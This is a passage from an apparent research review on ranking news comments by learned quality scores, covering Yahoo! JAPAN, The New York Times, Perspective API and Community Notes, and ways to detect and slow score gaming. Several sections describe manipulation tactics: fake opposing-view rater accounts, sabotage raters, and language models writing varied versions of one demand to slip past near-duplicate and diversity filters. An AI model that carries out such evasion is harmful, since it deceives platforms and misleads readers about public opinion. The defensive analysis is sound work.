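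The experts' judgement matters more here than the 2.73 percent. The competition had programs rank about six comments per article. In an earlier round of the experts' evaluation, articles had 3,406 comments on average, and the service displays only three of them first. Rare but serious errors can do the most damage when fewer than one comment in a thousand is selected. Even among six comments, Model-17 was slightly worse than the baseline at finding the right top three, with 72.0 percent correct against 73.3.

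In that earlier round, the experts also compared the baseline with simpler rankings. They preferred ranking by constructiveness (average rank 1.77) to ranking by length (2.20), likes (2.61) or recency (3.42). This is good evidence that a trained score can choose better comments than likes do, at least according to people who run the service.

People had written all of these comments under the old ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues end their account when the service adopts Model-17 and do not report what users wrote afterwards. Yahoo! JAPAN is the clearest case of a large site that ranks comments by a learned quality score, but its published results cover only how the model selects comments, not how rewarding the score affects what people write.

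### A program helps the moderators

In June 2017, The New York Times launched a moderation system built with Jigsaw. A program estimates how likely the newspaper's moderators are to reject each new comment. Moderators see the comments arranged by this estimate and check samples from different parts of the range before deciding what to publish. Because the estimate influences whether a comment appears at all, people who want their comments read have a reason to write ones that the program rates as unlikely to be rejected.

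*Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compares the 12 months before the change to AI-assisted moderation with the same calendar months four years later, using data on 79,824 articles and 3.6 million comments. After adjusting for factors such as article length and placement in the print edition, Rajadesingan estimates that the share of articles open to comments rose from 12 to 27 percent for social issues such as abortion, and from 9 to 25 percent for other topics. The largest increases were in lighter sections such as crosswords and real estate.

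Opening more articles to comments did not visibly lower the quality of the comments the newspaper published. Rajadesingan scored 120,000 comments on social issues for eight problems, including incoherence, lack of substance and attacks on other commenters. The share of comments with any given problem changed by no more than 1.17 percentage points. The share of toxic comments rose by about half, but only from 1.9 to 2.9 percent. Results varied by section, and comments on business articles got worse on nearly every measure.

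The stability is less informative than it seems. Only published comments were available, so moderators could have blocked a flood of bad submissions without it showing in the data. Most of the classifiers were also trained on the newspaper's moderation decisions, much like the program that now assists the moderators. If such a program filters comments before publication, similar classifiers will probably flag few of those that get through, whether or not readers would find fault with them.

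Two people hand-labelled 100 comments from each period, and the classifiers were about equally accurate in both periods. This makes it less likely that people had learned to write comments that fool the classifiers, but 100 comments per period could reveal only a large change in accuracy. The study also had no comparison site, and the newspaper gained many subscribers over these years. Rajadesingan therefore treats the findings as suggestive.

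### Perspective, from measure to standard

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier Perspective opened to outside users in 2017. It was free and easy to use, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It will not help users move to a replacement.

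Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. One of their main complaints is that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers they could pin or publishing a list of changes. They describe a 2023 study in which researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version of the model. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking.

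The newer version may well have been more accurate. But a newspaper that hid every comment above a fixed toxicity threshold could have seen its share of hidden comments fall sharply overnight, and might have concluded that its readers had become more polite. Anyone looking for drift in a comment section first has to rule out a change in the scoring model, which can shift scores even when the writing stays the same.

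Hartmann and colleagues also describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained new programs on those labels, and then used Perspective again to judge the results. If Perspective wrongly rates a comment as toxic because its author mentions being gay, as an early version did, a program that learns this error scores higher than one that avoids it. Developers also used Perspective to remove text from the training data of language models, and then to test those models.

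Hartmann and colleagues use Strathern's version of Goodhart's law to conclude that Perspective stopped working as a measure once it became the standard. This seems right about the circular tests, but the mechanism isn't the same as when a commenter pads a text. Many of Perspective's errors were there from the start, and the circular use spread them and made them harder to notice. The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how much harm the circularity did.

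Perspective's closure also affects the evidence from The New York Times. Wang and Diakopoulos used its scores in their quality measure, and Rajadesingan ran the comments through it, so nobody will be able to repeat either analysis on new comments with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help researchers compare a successor with the tool, but these scores don't cover new texts.

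### Has anyone caught writers gaming a quality score?

None of these studies documents writers gaming the score. Scores that rise faster than coders' ratings would be a sign of gaming, but a study would also have to show that writers knew or guessed what raised the score.

Some of the conditions for gaming do exist. The Stack Overflow experiment shows that people respond to small rewards, and Wang and Diakopoulos cite earlier research in which users of the same site changed their behaviour to earn badges. Böwing and Gildersleve, drawing on other work, warn that ranking by votes can lead people to write for votes instead of quality. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its published documentation did not mention this. An insult at the end of a long comment could therefore have gone unscored, but they report no case of anyone deliberately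 exploiting this.

The lack of documented gaming is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because hardly anyone has been able to observe it. Editors chose the New York Times Picks and the featured comments on NU.nl, so commenters who wanted to be featured had to impress people rather than a program. The New York Times also uses a program to screen comments, but researchers can't see the rejected ones. At Yahoo! JAPAN, a program chooses the top comments, but the published studies only cover the period up to the day it took over.

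Yahoo! JAPAN could test fairly cheaply whether writers have learned to suit the program. It has 59,120 comments from before the change, each scored by crowd workers. It could have new workers rate recent comments under the same instructions, along with some of the old ones to check that standards haven't shifted, and run Model-17 on both sets. If writers have adapted, the gap between Model-17's scores and the workers' ratings should have grown most among people who comment often.

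## Safeguards and the evidence for them

When a site ranks comments by a score, the score can drift, meaning it gradually becomes a worse measure of what people want from the discussion. The site has several ways to notice or slow drift, but hardly anyone has tested them in comment sections. Much of the evidence comes from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate the notes.

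### A measure kept out of the ranking

The simplest check is a second measure that the ranking does not use. Each month a site could draw comments at random and have coders rate them without seeing their scores or dates. It could also ask people like Dana whether they felt heard.

Suppose a site starts highlighting high-scoring comments, and over six months the average score rises from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5. Coders rate 200 comments from the first month and 200 from the sixth, and the two averages are the same. If individual comments' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average score has risen by half a standard deviation. The coders' result is uncertain by about 0.2 standard deviations either way, so quality as coders judge it may have improved slightly, but by much less than the scores rose. The site should stop presenting the higher scores as evidence of better comments.

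Even with flat ratings, the score could have risen without anyone gaming it. The developers may have changed the program, which the site can check by rescoring the first month's comments. More people may have started polishing their comments with a language model, or the news may have brought topics that invite proposals. Highlighting may also have helped despite the flat ratings, because the comments might have got worse without it. And if the coders rated only reasoning, they would have missed any improvement in how well people answered each other.

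Small samples are a common weakness of such checks. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, had ten independent evaluators judge 80 notes from before a change in X's selection rule and 80 from after. The average helpfulness score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but chance would produce a difference like this about 15 percent of the time. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 600 notes. The paper's discussion still lists higher helpfulness as a finding, though a sample of 160 notes is too small to support it.

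Surveys can reveal harms that a text score would miss. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, polarization fell slightly across the five ranking methods, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Survey responses are harder to get, however, and the last survey drew only 3,739, about 40 percent of the number of participants. The researchers also put a single question into people's feeds each week, and a newspaper could do the same cheaply.

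Commenters can't easily game a check when they don't know which comments the coders will see, but the site's own staff still can. A manager whose bonus depends on the blind ratings has a reason to prefer lenient coders. If developers train the ranking program on the ratings, those ratings no longer provide an independent check, so a site needs one set for training and another for checking.

### Highlighting a few comments at random

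Blind ratings can show whether the score picks better comments than chance would, but not whether highlighting those comments helps the discussion. A site can test this by regularly comparing the score's labels with random ones, as the ten-day German trial did. In that trial, random labels seemed to help about as much as AQuA's.

Suppose a site has 1,000 threads a month and highlights randomly chosen comments in 100 of them. Coders rate a sample of the later comments in every thread. After one month, the estimate of what the score contributes has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations of the thread averages. After a year, the margin is about 0.06. If the site continues, it can see whether the contribution shrinks. The drawback is that the highlighted comments are weaker in a tenth of its threads, though moderators can remove abusive comments before the random selection.

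Because commenters carry their habits between threads, the comparison would miss part of the damage from writing for the score.

In a lottery, adding "because" without a real reason doesn't improve a comment's chance of winning, but someone who posts ten comments has ten chances. The site can remove this advantage by drawing a commenter first and then one of that person's comments, though this stops working if people open extra accounts.

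### A floor or a shortlist

A site can also use the score without ranking comments by it. It can set a floor, so that the program removes only comments that score too low and the site orders the rest by time or at random. Or the program can shortlist comments for an editor to choose from.

The earlier example of 100 comments, with errors that follow a bell curve, shows what each option costs.

| How the site picks three comments | Their average value |
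|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 0 |
| At random from the 50 highest scores | 0.56 |
| The three highest scores | 1.56 |
| A perfect editor chooses from the ten highest scores | about 2.0 |
| A perfect editor reads all 100 | 2.20 |

When scoring errors are this regular, a floor loses most of the benefit that ranking could bring. A floor makes more sense when a few worthless comments get full marks, since they then have no better chance than any other comment above it. It also weakens the incentive to pad comments, because there is no reward for scoring above the floor. The shortlist does better than ranking in both situations, as long as the editor is good and has time to read ten comments per article.

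Yahoo! JAPAN News uses programs to enforce a minimum standard for comments. Under its published comment policy, a program automatically deletes inappropriate comments. On articles with many comments, the service also hides the whole comment section if the program finds too many offending ones. That protects readers, but a group that dislikes a discussion could try to close it by posting abuse. A minimum standard also shifts attempts to game the system toward just passing the threshold, and changing one word may be enough to get a comment through.

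The best study of a shortlist comes from the Dutch site NU.nl, where articles averaged 278 comments in 2020 and moderators featured about three per article. In *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom*, Waterschoot (2023) trained a program on the moderators' past choices, then had four moderators each judge comments from 15 articles. Half the comments were the program's recommendations and half were random others, shuffled so that the moderators couldn't tell them apart. In all but one article, the moderators found at least one recommended comment worth featuring.

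The moderators agreed with one another only moderately (an alpha of 0.62), and they passed over 42.3 percent of the comments that NU.nl had featured. These differences in judgment are a reason to give moderators a choice instead of a finished ranking. Journalists in earlier research also said they wanted a choice. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations saved time or led to better choices than moderators would have made without them.

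The program also relied very little on the text. A version that used likes, replies, word counts and the commenter's record reached an F1 score of 0.44 for finding featured comments, while a version that used only the text reached 0.13. The featured comments that the program correctly recommended averaged 37 likes, and those it missed averaged 3. A first-time commenter with a useful fact but no likes would probably never reach the editor, though someone whose friends liked their comment might.

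Commenters can also tailor their writing to editors' preferences, such as the preference for positive, complex comments that Böwing and Gildersleve found at *Der Standard*. Unlike a fixed program, though, an editor can notice when the same trick is used repeatedly.

### Ranking for variety

None of this prevents a page of good comments that all make the same point. After Yahoo! JAPAN began ranking comments by constructiveness, similar ones gathered at the top, even though many different comments came in. In the service's January 2023 survey, users strongly favoured comments that gave them a new insight or another view of the article.

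According to Yahoo! JAPAN's April 2023 press release, *Yahoo!ニュース、コメント欄でより多様な意見が上位に表示されやすくなる独自AI「コメント多様化モデル」の導入を開始*, the service then added a "comment diversification model". The model works out what each comment means, groups similar comments, and places a representative comment from each group near the top. It runs alongside the constructiveness ranking on articles with enough comments.

In the earlier example, where nearly all of the fifty residents propose a six-month trial of the barrier, the diversification model should show one of those proposals and leave room for the bus driver's comment.

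Yahoo! JAPAN hoped this would also weaken echo chambers, in which a row of similar comments makes an opinion look like the correct majority view and attracts more extreme versions of it. The release includes no measurements, so we don't know whether it worked. A site could start to check by having coders count the different arguments among the top comments before and after such a change.

A program that groups comments by similarity may put "The barrier will help the shops" and "The barrier will ruin the shops" together, because they are about the same thing, and show only one. Giving each group equal space can also mislead readers about how many people made each point, since the fifty residents get one comment, the same as the bus driver.

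A campaign could exploit the model by presenting one demand as a matter of safety, then trade, then air quality, so that each version falls into a different group. Yahoo! JAPAN's policy bans near-identical comments and the use of several accounts to make an opinion look widespread. The ban on near-identical comments catches copying, but a language model can get around it by writing twenty versions with almost no phrases in common.

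### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking promotes content that people on different sides approve of. X adopted it for Community Notes in February 2022. Until then, a note appeared if enough raters called it helpful, so a large camp could get its own notes shown.

Raters give a note 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. In simple form, the algorithm assumes that

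rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates each person's viewpoint without any data on their politics. It finds the numbers that best reproduce all past ratings, so people who often rate the same notes differently get different viewpoint numbers. X shows a note only if its estimated helpfulness is about 0.40 or higher.

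Suppose the general average is 0.2, everyone's leniency is 0, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call a note helpful and ten at −1 call it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a note viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden although 90 percent of raters liked it. If 70 percent of each camp call another note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, and X shows it. The old rule required 84 percent approval and would have decided both cases the other way. (The real algorithm also pulls all these numbers towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

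For comments, this would mean scoring how readers respond to the text instead of judging the text itself. Padding would raise the score only if it impressed readers on the other side as well.

After the change, raters split less neatly into two opposing camps. Bertani and colleagues' measure of this split fell from 0.740 to 0.649, and it also fell among people who were active both before and after. X had announced the new rule in a banner, so these people may have adapted to it, but the study had no comparison group and Community Notes was growing at the time. Raters also became more negative, with the share of hostile interactions rising from 32 to 39 percent. This may be because new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus, and spotting a flaw takes less work than verifying a source.

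The main drawback is low coverage. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X had left 88 percent of notes undecided in data up to January 2025. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as in the real data, it missed more than 40 percent with every mix of honest raters they tried.

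This would probably be a bigger problem for comment sections. Notes that do appear on X take 26 hours on average, and The New York Times typically closes its comment sections after 24 hours, according to Rajadesingan. Most comments would never collect enough ratings from both sides.

A language model can fill the gap by predicting who would approve. One of the five methods that Stray and colleagues tested replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. On its own, this method had no statistically significant effect on polarization. Predicted approval is also another score computed from text, so it has all the weaknesses of such scores.

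Bridging systems can be manipulated, though it takes more planning than ballot stuffing. Selvam and colleagues simulated a group whose accounts first pose as people with opposing views and then all support the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings would have lifted up to 10.7 percent of recent notes with below-median helpfulness over the threshold. The simulation covered only the core formula, and X has other defences. Truong and colleagues simulated sabotage, and found that no helpful note got through once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down good notes, because the filter for unreliable raters could no longer separate these raters from the consensus.

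X responded to the first attack by recalculating each note's helpfulness using only ratings it had requested. If the result differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays hidden. Manipulators can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. This is the closest working example of a held-out, sampled check on a ranking. The researchers estimate that asking a random 1 percent of raters would make an attack a hundred times as expensive. Most of these researchers work or have worked on Community Notes, and their estimate comes from a cost model, not from attacks that the defence stopped.

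Machine-written text can also win approval from people with opposing political views. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found model-written notes more helpful than human-written ones, though this may be because the model's notes were better.

X provides an open interface for AI note writers, which *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) presents as a way to increase coverage. But developers can tune a writing program to please both sides, which isn't always what a discussion needs. If Dana's objection annoys everyone who wants the barrier, it will get a low bridging score, however good it is.

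### Publishing the criteria and retraining the program

Commenters can't aim for good reasoning if they don't know that the site's operators want it. Yahoo! JAPAN's *Yahoo!ニュース、不適切コメントへの対策として導入している深層学習を用いた自然言語処理モデル（AI）のAPIを無償提供開始* (2020) lists criteria such as evidence and new ideas in plain words. Honest commenters can use these criteria, but they give little help to someone trying to game the score, because they don't reveal which words or comment lengths the program rewards.

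Publishing the program itself is riskier. X releases the code of Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Selvam and colleagues needed both to find and fix the weakness, but anyone planning an attack can run the same calculations. The researchers think this would take negligible resources, and say X couldn't make it much harder without becoming less open.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Truong and colleagues studied X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok, which run similar systems, give researchers no access to their data or algorithms. This makes faults in those systems harder for outsiders to find but doesn't remove them. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since anyone can see which comments a site highlights. Campaigners with time to study those comments will learn the pattern before an ordinary resident does.

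A site can publish its criteria and the results of its blind checks, and give researchers access to the program under an agreement. It can keep secret which comments the coders will rate next, because this doesn't harm honest writers.

Retraining a scoring program helps when writers have learned its weaknesses, provided that coders have labelled recent comments, including padded ones. If the newly labelled comments are ones the old program highlighted, the new program may repeat its errors. Frequent retraining makes the score harder to game, but it also makes it harder for honest writers to know what the program rewards.

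Changing the scoring program also makes earlier and later scores hard to compare, as users of Perspective found when a new version changed their scores. To keep scores comparable, a site can run the old and new programs on the same comments. Suppose the old program's average was 2.0 in January and 2.4 in June, and the new program gives the June comments an average of 2.1. If the site had run only the new program in June, it would see a rise of 0.1 since January. Running both shows that the old score rose by 0.4 and that the new program scores the same comments 0.3 lower. The site should also run the new program on the January comments, because the gap between the programs may have been different before writers adapted. If those comments also average 2.1, the new program shows no improvement, and blind ratings can help decide which program is more accurate.
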